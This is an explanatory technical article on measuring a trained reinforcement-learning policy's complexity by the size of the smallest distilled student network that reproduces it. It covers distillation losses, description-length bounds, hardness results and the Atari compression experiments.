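# The smallest distilled network as a measure of a trained policy's complexity

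## What it means to copy a policy into a smaller network

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, to act by rewarding it. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to the next state, and training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Training produces a policy, which is the rule the agent uses to pick an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. In most current systems, a neural network computes that rule using anywhere from a few thousand to billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The number of weights is a poor guide to the rule's complexity, because a large network can compute a very simple rule.

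Policy distillation trains a second network, the student, to reproduce the action choices or action probabilities of a trained network, the teacher. If a small student succeeds, the teacher's policy was simple enough to fit into a small network. Researchers can then train smaller and smaller students until one fails to match the teacher. The size of the smallest student that matched is an upper bound on the policy's complexity.

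In a simple example, an agent moves left or right along a corridor of ten cells, with a coin in the tenth, at the right-hand end. The agent starts in any of the other nine cells. The only reward is 1 for reaching the coin, which ends the episode. The return is the total reward an agent collects in an episode, here 1 or 0. Researchers usually discount it, multiplying a reward by a factor γ (0.99, say) for each step of delay, so that a quick route gives a higher return than a slow one.

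Suppose training yields an agent that goes right in every cell. Its policy is very simple, but its objective, meaning what its behaviour aims at, is harder to identify. It could be the coin or the end of the corridor, because the coin was always there during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a platform game with the coin always at the end of the level. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it.

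Researchers copied classifiers into smaller models before they copied policies. *Model compression* (Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2006) compressed ensembles of hundreds or thousands of classifiers into single smaller models that could run where memory and time were limited. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2014) reports that those small networks were often as accurate as the ensembles, with a thousandth of the parameters. Its own experiments copied deep networks into shallow ones. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) named the method distillation and argued that the knowledge in a trained model is its mapping from inputs to outputs, whatever weights implement it. In late 2015, *Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015) and *Actor-Mimic* (Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov, 2015) distilled agents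 that play Atari video games.

Compression is still a minority use of policy distillation. Spigler (2025) points out in *Proximal Policy Distillation* that reinforcement-learning networks are usually small already, and that people more often distil a policy to move it into a larger network or to merge several policies into one. Published student networks are therefore seldom attempts to make the smallest possible copy.

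### The procedure

Rusu and colleagues used deep Q-networks (DQNs) as teachers. A DQN takes in the last few frames of a game and outputs one number per action, the Q-value, which estimates the discounted return after that action. The agent plays the action with the highest Q-value.

The researchers froze the teacher's weights and had it play with 5% of its actions replaced by random ones to vary the games. They stored each input with the teacher's Q-values in a buffer that held ten hours of play, or 540,000 decisions. After each new hour of play, they made 10,000 updates to the student's weights, each of which moved its outputs on a small batch of stored inputs closer to the teacher's. The updates did not use rewards. Each student trained on 500 hours of play, less than half as much as its teacher. In the test, the student played alone from positions that human experts had reached, so that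 it could not score by repeating a memorised sequence of moves.

In the corridor, the teacher's record has only nine lines, one for each cell without the coin. Each line gives a value for left and a value for right, and the student trains on these nine lines.

The stored inputs are the distillation states, and they don't have to come from the teacher's own play. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) compared teacher-driven play with student-driven play, in which the teacher only supplies its action probabilities for the states the student reaches. A nearly deterministic teacher visits a small part of the state space, so a student trained only on those states meets unfamiliar ones when it drifts off the teacher's path. Student-driven play fills some of that gap. The choice of states can matter a good deal. In *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss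 and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (2026), students trained with the same teacher, loss, optimizer and training budget recovered either part or all of the lost driving behaviour, depending on which driving curricula supplied the states.

*Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025) distinguishes offline distillation, in which the student learns from a fully trained teacher, from online distillation, in which the student learns while the teacher is still improving. Only offline distillation is suitable for measuring complexity, because a teacher that keeps changing has no single policy to measure.

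### Three losses

The training loss measures how far the student is from the teacher. Rusu and colleagues tried three losses. In state $s$, the teacher and student output lists of action values, $q^T(s)$ and $q^S(s)$, and the student's action probabilities are $p_S(a\mid s)$.

One loss uses only the teacher's best action $a^*$ and pushes up the probability the student gives it:

$$L_{\text{best}} = -\sum_s \log p_S(a^*\mid s)$$

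Training the student on the teacher's chosen action discards how much better that action is than the alternatives. In the seventh cell of the corridor, three steps from the coin, going right has a value of 0.99² ≈ 0.980 and going left has a value of 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.961, because the agent can turn round and lose only two steps. The student's target is "right", as it would be if going left led off a cliff. When two actions have nearly equal values, errors in the teacher's estimates can decide which one becomes the target, and the student then learns to reproduce those errors.

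Squared error goes to the other extreme and preserves every value:

$$L_{\text{sq}} = \sum_s \lVert q^T(s) - q^S(s)\rVert^2$$

A student with a small squared error can still choose the wrong action, because actions depend on tiny differences between values. In the seventh cell, a student that outputs 0.970 for right and 0.971 for left has a squared error of about 0.0002, but it goes left when it should go right. Another student that outputs 1.5 for right and 1.4 for left chooses the correct action, even though its error is about two thousand times larger.

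The third loss first turns the teacher's values into probabilities with a softmax at temperature $\tau$, then measures the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from those probabilities to the student's:

$$p_\tau(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{q^T(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{q^T(s,b)/\tau}}, \qquad L_{\text{KL}} = \sum_s\sum_a p_\tau(a\mid s)\,\ln\frac{p_\tau(a\mid s)}{p_S(a\mid s)}$$

The divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The temperature sets how much a given margin between Q-values affects the probabilities. At $\tau = 1$, the target in the seventh cell is 50.5% right and 49.5% left. At $\tau = 0.01$, the value Rusu and colleagues settled on, it is about 88% to 12%. At this lower temperature, a clear preference becomes a near-certain target while a near-tie stays close to even, so the student is penalized little for failing to copy the teacher's noise. Q-values also differ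 widely in scale from game to game, and Parisotto and colleagues used a softmax partly because probabilities remove that difference.

Hinton and colleagues had instead raised the temperature. A good digit classifier gives nearly all the probability to one digit, so most of what it has learned is in the tiny probabilities it gives the others, such as whether a particular 2 looks more like a 3 or a 7. A high temperature makes these large enough for the student to learn from. They also showed that when both networks use a very high temperature, distillation amounts to minimising the squared error between their logits (the raw scores before the softmax), provided the logits are centred on zero. As the teacher's temperature falls towards zero, the KL loss becomes the best-action loss, unless the teacher has several actions tied for best.

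With students of exactly the teacher's architecture, Rusu and colleagues obtained these scores, as percentages of the teacher's:

| Loss | Breakout | Freeway | Pong | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action only | 77.6 | 101.4 | 94.9 | 147.6 |
| Squared error on values | 33.9 | 99.4 | 94.4 | 122.2 |
| KL divergence, τ = 0.01 | 94.7 | 103.5 | 100.9 | 155.0 |

In the Breakout column, the student trained with squared error ended at a third of the teacher's score, even though it could have matched the teacher exactly by having the same weights. KL is not always the best loss, though. Ba and Caruana, working with speech and image classifiers, got their best copies from squared error on logits.

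### Equal return and equal actions

All the figures in that table are scores. Reproducing a teacher can mean earning the same return or taking the same actions, and a student can do the first without doing the second.

In a three-by-three grid, an agent starts in the bottom-left corner, a coin sits in the top-right corner, and the agent can only move up or right. One policy goes up until it meets the wall and then goes right, while another goes right first and then up. Both reach the coin in four moves and earn the same return, so by that measure the second policy is a perfect copy of the first. But they choose differently in the four cells where both moves are open, and agree only in the four cells along the top and right-hand walls, where a single useful move remains. The second policy's action agreement with the first, meaning the share of tested states in which student and teacher choose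 the same action, is therefore 50%. This can also happen in larger environments. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) note in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* that optimal policies in their gridworld are not unique, because many shortest paths lead to the goal.

Papers on classifiers call a student's agreement with its teacher "fidelity". In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distinguish fidelity from performance and observe that a student can outperform its teacher only by failing to match it. The Q*bert student with 155% of its teacher's score is therefore a better player but an imperfect copy. Spigler's method encourages such differences because it trains the student on the game's rewards as well as the teacher's outputs. Similarly, for language models, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025),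 in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, found no statistically significant correlation between how well a student performed on mathematical reasoning tasks and how often it gave the teacher's answer.

A student that takes the same action as its teacher in every state is guaranteed the same return, but one that does so in nearly every state is not. Suppose a student in the corridor goes right everywhere except in the fifth cell, where it goes left. It agrees with its teacher in eight of the nine states, or 89%. Yet if it starts in any of the first five cells, it ends up moving back and forth between the fourth and fifth forever, so it reaches the coin from only four of the nine starting cells.

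Two networks can also agree often without one having copied the other. Stanton and colleagues point out that classifiers with 75% and 95% accuracy must agree on at least 70% of inputs, even if they were trained separately. Their control is to distil a second student in the same way from an unrelated teacher and check whether it agrees with the first teacher just as often. Agents need this control as much as classifiers do, since any two competent agents will avoid the same hazards.

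A student rarely agrees fully with its teacher. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), an image-classification study, fidelity always fell short of 100% even though teacher and student had the same architecture. Anyone looking for the smallest matching student therefore has to say how much mismatch is tolerable and whether it is measured in return or in actions.

### Why the smallest match is an upper bound

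The smallest-student size is the size of the smallest student found that matches the teacher to a stated tolerance, for a stated architecture, training procedure and set of states. It gives an upper bound on the policy's complexity because a matching student is itself a description of the policy, to within the tolerance and on those states. If a network with 60,000 weights matches the teacher, the policy does not require a million. Ba and Caruana argued similarly about classifiers that if a small network can mimic a function, the function was never too complex for a small network. They concluded that the complexity of a learned model and the size of the network best suited to learning it are different things. The Atari students support this for agents, at least as far as scores go, since networks with a fifteenth of the teacher's weights played about as well.

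A student network that matches the teacher gives an upper bound on the policy's complexity, but a student's failure does not give a lower bound. The student may fail because no setting of its weights matches the teacher (a capacity failure), or because such a setting exists and training does not find it (a training failure). The failure alone does not show which kind it is. Ba and Caruana found a case where capacity was not the limit. A shallow network with about 12 million parameters had a 23.1% error rate on a speech task when trained on the original labels, while a shallow network of about the same size had a 21.6% error rate when trained to imitate an ensemble of deep networks. A better training method can therefore reduce the size of the smallest successful student without changing the policy's complexity. The number of weights is also a crude measure, since a single weight can store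 many digits, and the formal version of the bound counts bits instead.

The smallest student for the corridor agent that always goes right needs no connection to its input. One number that favours "right" is enough, however large the teacher is. An agent that heads for the coin wherever it lies has a more complicated policy, because it has to compare its own position with the coin's. But the two agents act identically on the nine original states, so the same one-number student copies both there. The definition should therefore include the set of states.

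The corridor also suggests why a measure of complexity would be useful for studying which goals training selects. When several objectives fit the training environment equally well, something other than reward must determine which one the policy learns, and many researchers suspect it is simplicity. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, argue that limited network size and the biases of training both favour compressed policies. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up unintended goals partly because these can rest on simpler features. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning in general as a trade-off between the length of a hypothesis's description and the length of the data's description given that hypothesis. On their account, a network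 moves from a simple shortcut to a more complex feature only once there is enough data for the complex feature to shorten the description of the data by more than it lengthens the description of the hypothesis.

Elliott and colleagues make the trade exact for agents, in an idealised Bayesian model of training. Regret is the gap between the best possible return and the return a policy earns. After $n$ episodes, the model favours a simpler policy over a better one as long as

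$$\Delta\lambda \cdot \log n > n \cdot \Delta G,$$

where $\Delta G$ is the simpler policy's extra regret and $\Delta\lambda$ is the better policy's extra complexity. How closely ordinary training follows this model is still open, but their experiments fit it. Agents that had to reach a piece of cheese, often in the top-left corner of a grid, first moved up or left at random, then went to the corner by way of the cheese if it was on the route, and finally went straight to the cheese wherever it was. The average complexity estimate rose from 28 to 126 to 329 over these stages.

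The local learning coefficient describes the shape of the regret function around the agent's particular weights. It drifted downwards late in training even though the policy hardly changed. Estimating it requires access to those weights and to the reward, whereas distillation needs only states and the teacher's outputs on them.

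## What theory says about the bound

Saying that a matching student limits how complex a policy can be requires a definition of complexity that does not mention networks. The description length of a function is the number of bits needed to write it down. Its Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that computes it.

Let $s_{1:n}$ be the $n$ tested states and $a_{1:n}$ the teacher's top action in each. The quantity to bound is $K(a_{1:n}\mid s_{1:n})$, the length of the shortest program that prints the teacher's actions given the states as input. An example in *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013) shows why the states should be included as input. An environment emits random bits and rewards the agent for repeating each one. The list of actions is then as hard to compress as the bits, although the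 policy is trivial. A program that can read the states only has to copy them, so its length reflects the policy rather than the noise in the environment.

### The chain of inequalities

Choose a type of student network and a code for writing its weights as bits, and let $B(w)$ be the number of bits the code uses for the student with weights $w$. Let $\hat w$ be a student that training found and that takes the teacher's action in all $n$ states. Then

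$$K(a_{1:n}\mid s_{1:n}) \;\le\; \min_{w\ \text{matches}} B(w) + c \;\le\; B(\hat w) + c.$$

The left-hand inequality holds because any matching student can be turned into a program that prints its actions. The program consists of the student's code and an interpreter that decodes the weights, runs the network on each state and prints the action with the highest output. Its length is $B(w) + c$, where $c$ is the length of the interpreter. Since $K$ is the length of the shortest program that prints these actions, $K \le B(w) + c$ for every matching student, including the shortest. The right-hand inequality holds because $\hat w$ is itself a matching student, so the shortest one cannot be longer than $\hat w$.

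The gap on the right may arise because training missed a shorter student of the same type, and the gap on the left may arise because the shortest program is not a network of that type.

The constant $c$ is the same for every policy, but it depends on the interpreter, the architecture, the scheme for encoding the weights and the programming language. Switching languages changes every Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be thousands of bits. Some codes also include the training procedure in the constant. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) analyses one in which the sender and receiver share the architecture, the initial weights, the optimizer and its settings, and all the unlabelled inputs before any message is sent.

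An interpreter with a built-in instruction for the teacher's own policy would reduce $B$ to a single bit and move everything else into $c$, so the interpreter has to be fixed before anyone looks at the teacher. A milder version of this problem is hard to avoid, since an architecture designed for images already encodes some information about what matters in a video game. Trying many architectures and keeping the best is less of a worry, because naming one of 64 candidates takes only six bits.

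### Weights and bits

In the corridor from the introduction, a student with a single weight that favours "right" copies the teacher in all nine states. Storing that weight as an ordinary 32-bit number takes more space than listing the teacher's nine actions, which takes nine bits. But only the weight's sign matters, so one bit is enough. The student has one weight whether it is stored in 32 bits or in one.

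Larger networks have the same slack. Quantisation, which rounds weights to fewer bits, shortens a student's description without removing any weights, as long as the rounding does not change its actions. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best quantisation methods for large language models use four bits per weight or fewer, with a minor loss of performance. It also explains why no such method can reach the true description length. A network with billions of weights that has trained on only a few examples since its random initialisation must be highly compressible, because the random seed and those examples are enough to rebuild it. Yet its final weights look neither sparse nor regular, and too much rounding changes the outputs.

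Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, measured how much the choice of code matters. They asked how many bits it takes to send the labels of two image collections to someone who already has the images: MNIST, with 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, with 50,000 small photographs. These are the costs in thousands of bits, with different networks in different rows:

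| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list of labels | 199 | 166 |
| Network with 32-bit weights | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Network after pruning, quantisation and similar | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Prequential code | 4.1 | 45.3 |

Networks written out weight by weight were much longer than the lists they were supposed to compress, even after pruning and quantisation. The prequential code, which doesn't include the weights, was much shorter than the lists.

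For a policy, the prequential code works as follows. The sender and receiver both have the states and the same untrained student. The sender encodes the teacher's action in the first state using the student's probabilities, which costs $-\log_2 p$ bits if the student gave that action probability $p$. The receiver decodes the action, and both train their copies of the student on it in exactly the same way. They then move on to the next state with a slightly better student. The total is

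$$L_{\text{preq}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_i(a_i\mid s_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the student trained on the first $i-1$ actions. In practice one retrains after blocks of states and not after every state. The total is a valid upper bound on $K(a_{1:n}\mid s_{1:n})$, up to the constant, because the receiver ends up with every action. It depends on how quickly the student learns, and its number of weights does not enter.

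One can also try to separate the length of the student from the length of the actions. Blier and Ollivier subtract the length of the same actions when encoded with the fully trained student, and Marty and colleagues describe the remainder as the area between the learning curve and its final level. The remainder is a useful estimate, but Qiu and colleagues note that it does not correspond to any working code, so nobody can rebuild the student from that many bits. An upper bound therefore requires the whole sum, without the subtraction.

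Their own method, requential coding, does give a working code for a distilled student. The student generates candidate training examples from a random seed that both sides share, and the message records only which candidate the teacher accepts. If the teacher's distribution is $Q$ and the student's is $P$, this takes about $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ bits, which is small when the two distributions are similar. On text and image models with 100 million weights, requential coding used one to two orders of magnitude fewer bits per token than prequential coding. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), which compares estimates of how much a model has learned, found that the prequential estimate was typically several times larger than the requential one.

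A policy may gain less, because if the teacher always takes its top action, the divergence from teacher to student is $-\log_2$ of the probability the student gives that action, which is also the prequential code length for that action. Any reduction in code length would have to come from a series of easier intermediate teachers that stay close to the student as it learns, or from copying softened action probabilities.

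Qiu and colleagues found a more serious problem with counting weights. At a fixed loss, the requential code became shorter as the number of weights grew by two orders of magnitude, so the network with the fewest weights had the longest code. They caution that larger models also use more computation for compression, and that smaller models might compress further with the same amount. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on policies, but there is no reason to assume that reducing a student's weight count moves it towards the shortest description.

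### The price of errors

The chain assumes perfect agreement, which students rarely reach. The repair is to attach a list of corrections. If the student picks the wrong action in $m$ of $n$ states and there are $A$ actions, the corrections have to identify the $m$ states and give the right action in each. There are $\binom{n}{m}$ ways to choose the states and $A-1$ remaining actions in each of them, so the corrections cost about

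$$\log_2\binom{n}{m} + m\log_2(A-1)$$

bits, plus at most $\log_2(n+1)$ bits to say what $m$ is. In the corridor, a student that goes left only in the fifth cell needs $\log_2 9 \approx 3.2$ bits to identify the cell. It needs nothing for the action, because only one alternative exists. With that correction it reaches the coin from everywhere.

With a million states, 18 actions and a 1% error rate, identifying the 10,000 states with errors takes about 80,800 bits and specifying the correct actions takes about 40,900, for a total of roughly 122,000 bits. The total falls to about 15,500 bits at a 0.1% error rate and rises to about 878,000 at 10%.

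A larger student shortens the whole description only if the errors it removes save more bits than its extra weights add. At an error rate of about 1%, removing one more error saves about 10.7 bits. An extra 32-bit weight must therefore remove at least three errors to be worthwhile, while an extra 4-bit weight needs to remove only one.

If the student outputs probabilities, they give another way to measure its errors in bits. Encoding the teacher's action in each state takes $-\log_2 p_S(a^*\mid s)$ bits, and the sum over states is the best-action loss from the introduction, measured in bits. An error adds few bits if the student was unsure and many if it was confident. Neither method accounts for the consequences of an error, so one that sends the agent off a cliff is treated the same as one between two equally good routes.

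If a student matches the teacher's return but not its actions, one can leave out the corrections, and the bound then limits the complexity of the simplest policy with that return. The teacher's own policy may be much more complex. Hernández-Orallo studied the complexity of the simplest policy with the best possible return, as a measure of an environment's difficulty. He warned that this complexity can change abruptly with the required return. In a plot he made up as an illustration, the best policy has complexity 30 and an almost equally good one has complexity 14.

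### When a list is shorter than a student

The most direct way to describe a policy on $n$ states is to list its actions, which takes $\log_2 A$ bits per state when there are $A$ possible actions. With Atari's 18 joystick actions, that is about 4.17 bits per state. A student is informative about the policy only if it takes fewer bits to describe than this list.

One of the Atari students that Rusu and colleagues trained has 113,346 weights. At 32 bits each, the weights take about 3.6 million bits, so the student is shorter than a plain list of the teacher's actions only beyond roughly 870,000 states. If the student made 1% errors, this threshold would rise to about 896,000. If its weights could be rounded to four bits without changing its actions, the threshold would fall to about 109,000. The list can also be shortened by giving common actions short symbols. For a teacher that takes one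 action half the time and spreads the rest evenly over the other 17, such a code needs about 3.0 bits per state, and a student with 32-bit weights has to cover 1.2 million states to be shorter.

Listing the 18-way choices for the 540,000 decisions in one full buffer would take about 2.3 million bits, which is less than the student takes, so the student is useless as a bound there. Listing them for the roughly 27 million decisions in the student's whole training would take about 113 million bits, thirty times as many as the student. This reversal comes only from the larger set of states.

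The corrections also get longer as the set of states grows, while the student's length stays fixed. At a 1% error rate, 27 million states would need about 3.3 million bits of corrections, nearly as many as the student itself. With still more states, corrections would make up most of the bound, so matching the policy more closely would matter more than shrinking the network.

The list also limits a policy's complexity on $n$ states to at most $n\log_2 A$ plus a constant, however elaborate the teacher is elsewhere. A low figure on a small test set may therefore reflect the size of the set more than the simplicity of the teacher. Unlike the list, which covers only the states in the set, a student produces an action in every state, though the action may be wrong.

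### Failing to find a smaller student

Both inequalities in the chain bound the policy's complexity from above, so a failed student doesn't provide a lower bound. Suppose students with 60,000 weights match a teacher and every student with 30,000 weights fails. Even if poor training didn't cause the failures, a different architecture might have succeeded with 10,000 weights, or the shortest description of the policy might be a program unlike any trained network.

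The gap can be very large in extreme cases. If a teacher encrypts each state with a 128-bit key and reads its action off the result, a program for its policy needs only the encryption algorithm and the key, perhaps ten thousand bits altogether. A network with suitable weights could run the same algorithm. But a student that sees only states and actions could not tell the actions from random ones without breaking the cipher. It could match the teacher only by memorising, so on a million states its description would be about as long as a plain list of the actions, at over four million bits.

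Most policies have no description much shorter than a plain list of their actions, because there are $A^n$ ways to assign actions to $n$ states and far fewer short programs. Blier and Ollivier show that if the labels (here, the actions) are random, the chance that any code saves more than $\delta+1$ bits over the plain list is at most $2^{-\delta}$. For a saving of more than 21 bits, the chance is at most about one in a million. But trained policies are not random draws, and this counting argument cannot establish how complex a particular policy is. No general method can do so either, because no algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity.

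Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time. Hernández-Orallo proved that the shortest policy with the best possible reward over $t$ steps is no longer than a description of the environment plus a description of $t$, up to a constant. This is because a short program can simulate the environment, try every policy and keep the best. The rules of chess are short, so perfect chess has a short description too, but the program would take far too long to run. A student network has a fixed and fairly small number of operations for each move, so the smallest network that plays a game perfectly could be far larger than the shortest program that does.

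The question can be answered in principle if it is restricted to one type of student. With a fixed architecture and a fixed number of bits per weight, there are finitely many students, so one could test them all. But even 100 weights of four bits each allow $2^{400}$ settings, about $10^{120}$, which is too many to test in practice.

Complexity theory suggests that no fast algorithm can always find the size of the smallest student. If the student is a Boolean circuit, built from AND, OR and NOT gates, and the teacher has two actions, the question becomes whether any circuit with at most $s$ gates gives the right label on every listed example. Earlier work showed that this problem is NP-hard, according to *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues, 2026). A fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem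 whose solutions are quick to check, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

The new theorems in that paper go further, but they depend on a version of the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that certain logic problems take time exponential in the number of variables. *OpenAI and Anthropic Challenge 27-Year Hypothesis* (Cole, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced a disproof of the hypothesis in October 2026, and that OpenAI posted it in a form that a proof checker can verify. The older NP-hardness result does not depend on the hypothesis.

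The difficulty of finding the smallest circuit seems to depend on whether the specification leaves some inputs out. *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* (2025) credits Shuichi Hirahara with showing that *partial* minimum circuit size, in which the circuit may do anything on unlisted inputs, is NP-hard under randomized reductions. Whether the problem is still NP-hard when the table lists every input is an open question. Distillation is a partial problem, since the tested states are nearly always a small part of what the agent could meet.

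Mathematicians can sometimes prove, without searching, that every circuit for a task must exceed a certain size. Such proofs are rare and usually give weak bounds. In November 2026, an OpenAI model became the first to prove that circuits for element distinctness, the task of checking whether all items on a list are different, must grow faster than in proportion to the list. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) describes this as the first such bound for any problem of its kind. A trained policy is a much messier function than element distinctness, so a useful proof about one seems unlikely soon.

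### Networks whose minimum size is known

For a few artificial functions, the minimum is known at least roughly. Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and Moser (2024), in *CantorNet*, built a family of them from the zigzag

$$A(x) = \max\{-3x+1,\ 0,\ 3x-2\},$$

which falls from 1 to 0 over the first third of the interval from 0 to 1, stays at 0 over the middle third and climbs back to 1 over the last. Applying $A$ to its own output $k$ times gives a curve with $2^k$ sloping pieces. The network's task is to classify points of a square as lying above or below a rescaled copy of that curve.

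One network for the task follows the recursion by applying the same block of five neurons $k$ times, so its size grows in proportion to $k$. The other produces exactly the same boundary by assembling the region from straight-edged pieces, and the number of neurons it needs grows like $2^k$. At $k = 20$, the recursive network has about 100 neurons, while the other has more than 1.5 million in its first layer alone.

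Lewandowski and colleagues prove that no equivalent network can grow more slowly than the recursive one. A short counting argument leads to the same conclusion. The neurons are rectified linear units, each of which is on or off for a given input, so $N$ of them have at most $2^N$ on-off patterns. Within one pattern the network is linear, so it can contribute at most one straight piece to the boundary. A boundary with $2^k$ sloping pieces therefore needs at least $k$ neurons. This lower bound comes from the shape of the function, without relying on students that failed. It establishes the growth rate but not the exact minimum.

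If the network with 1.5 million neurons were the teacher, its size would be almost no guide to its complexity. The neuron count also overstates the complexity of the recursive network. Lewandowski and colleagues put that network's description length at order $k$, but all its blocks have the same weights, so a program with a loop needs only one copy of the block and the number $k$, which takes about $\log_2 k$ bits. They designed both networks by hand, which leaves open whether distillation would get from the large one to the small one.

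Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, found a case in which a computer can work out the exact minimum quickly. He considered networks with one hidden layer of $h$ units, which compute

$$f(x) = d + \sum_{i=1}^{h} a_i\tanh(b_i x + c_i),$$

and asked for the fewest hidden units that compute the identical function on all inputs. Such a network can be redundant in only a few ways. A unit may have an outgoing weight $a_i$ of zero, or an incoming weight $b_i$ of zero, in which case it adds a constant. Two units may have the same $b$ and $c$, or the same values with opposite signs, and can then merge. For example,

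$$2\tanh(x+1) + 3\tanh(-x-1) + 5\tanh(0.5)$$

uses three units, but it equals $-\tanh(x+1)$ plus a constant of about 2.31, so one unit is enough. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that a network with none of these redundancies is already as small as possible. Farrugia-Roberts's algorithm removes them all in a time proportional to $h\log h$.

Trained networks almost never contain exact redundancies, because two units may be nearly the same but nothing in training makes them exactly equal. Farrugia-Roberts therefore also asked how small a network can become if each weight can first change by up to $\varepsilon$. He proved that deciding whether some network within that distance reduces to $r$ units or fewer is NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard but a proposed answer is quick to check. The hard part is grouping the units. Each unit is a point with coordinates $(b_i, c_i)$, and the task is to cover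 all the points with as few small squares as possible, a problem that can encode arbitrary logic puzzles.

This problem differs slightly from finding the smallest student, because it measures closeness in weights rather than behaviour. A network with a much smaller neighbour is approximately compressible, but a network without one may be too, because very different weights can produce similar functions and a student only has to match on certain inputs. Farrugia-Roberts makes both points himself.

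He also warns against reading too much into the hardness result, because it concerns the worst case and its proof relies on contrived networks balanced between several ways of shrinking. Finding the best clusters in a dataset is also NP-hard, yet simple methods often do it well in practice. His greedy algorithm groups nearby units in worst-case time proportional to $h^2$. It returns a size that some nearby network is guaranteed to achieve, though this may not be the smallest such size.

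## Experiments that shrink the student

To see how small a student can be, researchers distil the same teacher into several sizes and record where performance drops. Rusu and colleagues did this for ten Atari games. Each teacher had 1,693,362 weights, and its three students had 427,874, 113,346 and 61,954, or about 25%, 7% and 4% as many. Training again took 500 hours of the teacher's play, and the tests again began from human experts' positions, 100 per game. The expert's points did not count, and the student played on for up to half an hour. These are the students' scores as percentages of their teachers':

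| Game | 427,874 weights | 113,346 weights | 61,954 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 87.1 | 85.3 | 75.2 |
| Breakout | 105.6 | 98.1 | 78.6 |
| Enduro | 142.5 | 141.3 | 117.1 |
| Freeway | 103.5 | 103.5 | 103.5 |
| Ms. Pacman | 102.5 | 86.4 | 96.2 |
| Pong | 100.6 | 103.7 | 96.9 |
| Q*bert | 129.6 | 130.6 | 107.9 |
| Riverraid | 109.3 | 102.7 | 84.1 |
| Seaquest | 142.7 | 163.5 | 137.4 |
| Space Invaders | 78.6 | 49.4 | 20.9 |
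| Geometric mean | 108.3 | 101.7 | 83.9 |

Measured by the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten ratios), students with a fifteenth of the teacher's weights matched its scores, and only the smallest students fell short. But results varied widely by game. As the students shrank, their score in Space Invaders fell from 78.6% of the teacher's to 49.4% and then 20.9%, while in Freeway it stayed at 103.5%. Without Space Invaders, the smallest students would average 98%.

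The size of the smallest matching student therefore depends on the game and on how close the match must be. If a match means at least 95% of the teacher's score, 61,954 weights are enough for six of the games and 113,346 for Breakout and Riverraid, but no student matches in Beamrider or Space Invaders. At 75%, the smallest student matches in every game except Space Invaders, which needs 427,874 weights. Where the smallest student matched, the experiment doesn't show at what size performance drops, because it included no smaller networks. A much smaller network might do just as well in Freeway, where all three students scored 26.7 points and Rusu and colleagues describe the teacher as virtually optimal.

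In Ms. Pacman, the student with 113,346 weights scored 86.4% and the one with 61,954 scored 96.2%. The two networks have identical layers for processing the image and differ only in the next layer, which has 128 units in the larger network and 64 in the smaller. The larger network could copy the smaller one exactly by setting the weights of its 64 extra units to zero, so its lower score must come from training or from chance in the test, not from a lack of capacity. Some of the other gaps in the table may have the same causes.

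That one layer holds about 95% of the teacher's weights, so the experiment mostly measured how narrow the layer can get. A student with a different shape or better training might have matched the teacher with fewer weights. Later work, such as *Real-time Policy Distillation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), tried another way of training students of about these sizes.

### Students that beat their teachers

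The middle-sized Seaquest student scored 163.5% of its teacher's points, so it did not reproduce the teacher's policy. The table therefore bounds only the complexity of a policy that earns the teacher's score. A teacher's mistakes are part of its policy, and a student that corrects them has an easier function to represent. Rusu and colleagues interpret the high scores similarly, as evidence that distillation regularises a policy.

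Rusu and colleagues suggest that a fifteenth of the weights is enough for the student because the final policy needs only part of the teacher's capacity, and that the teacher, a DQN, needs the rest to represent the series of different policies it goes through while learning. Smaller DQNs that learn directly from the game do considerably worse.

The same contrast appears in a very different task in *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks*. The agent chooses among 28 settings for how a mobile-phone mast encodes each packet of data, trading speed against the risk that the packet fails to arrive. The teacher had about 105,000 weights, and the students had about 15,000, 5,000 and 3,500. A network of the smallest size trained from rewards alone delivered 10% to 25% less data per user than the teacher, depending on the test scenario, while the distilled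 student of that size was at most 0.54% behind. Learning a good policy from rewards seems to require a larger network than representing that policy does.

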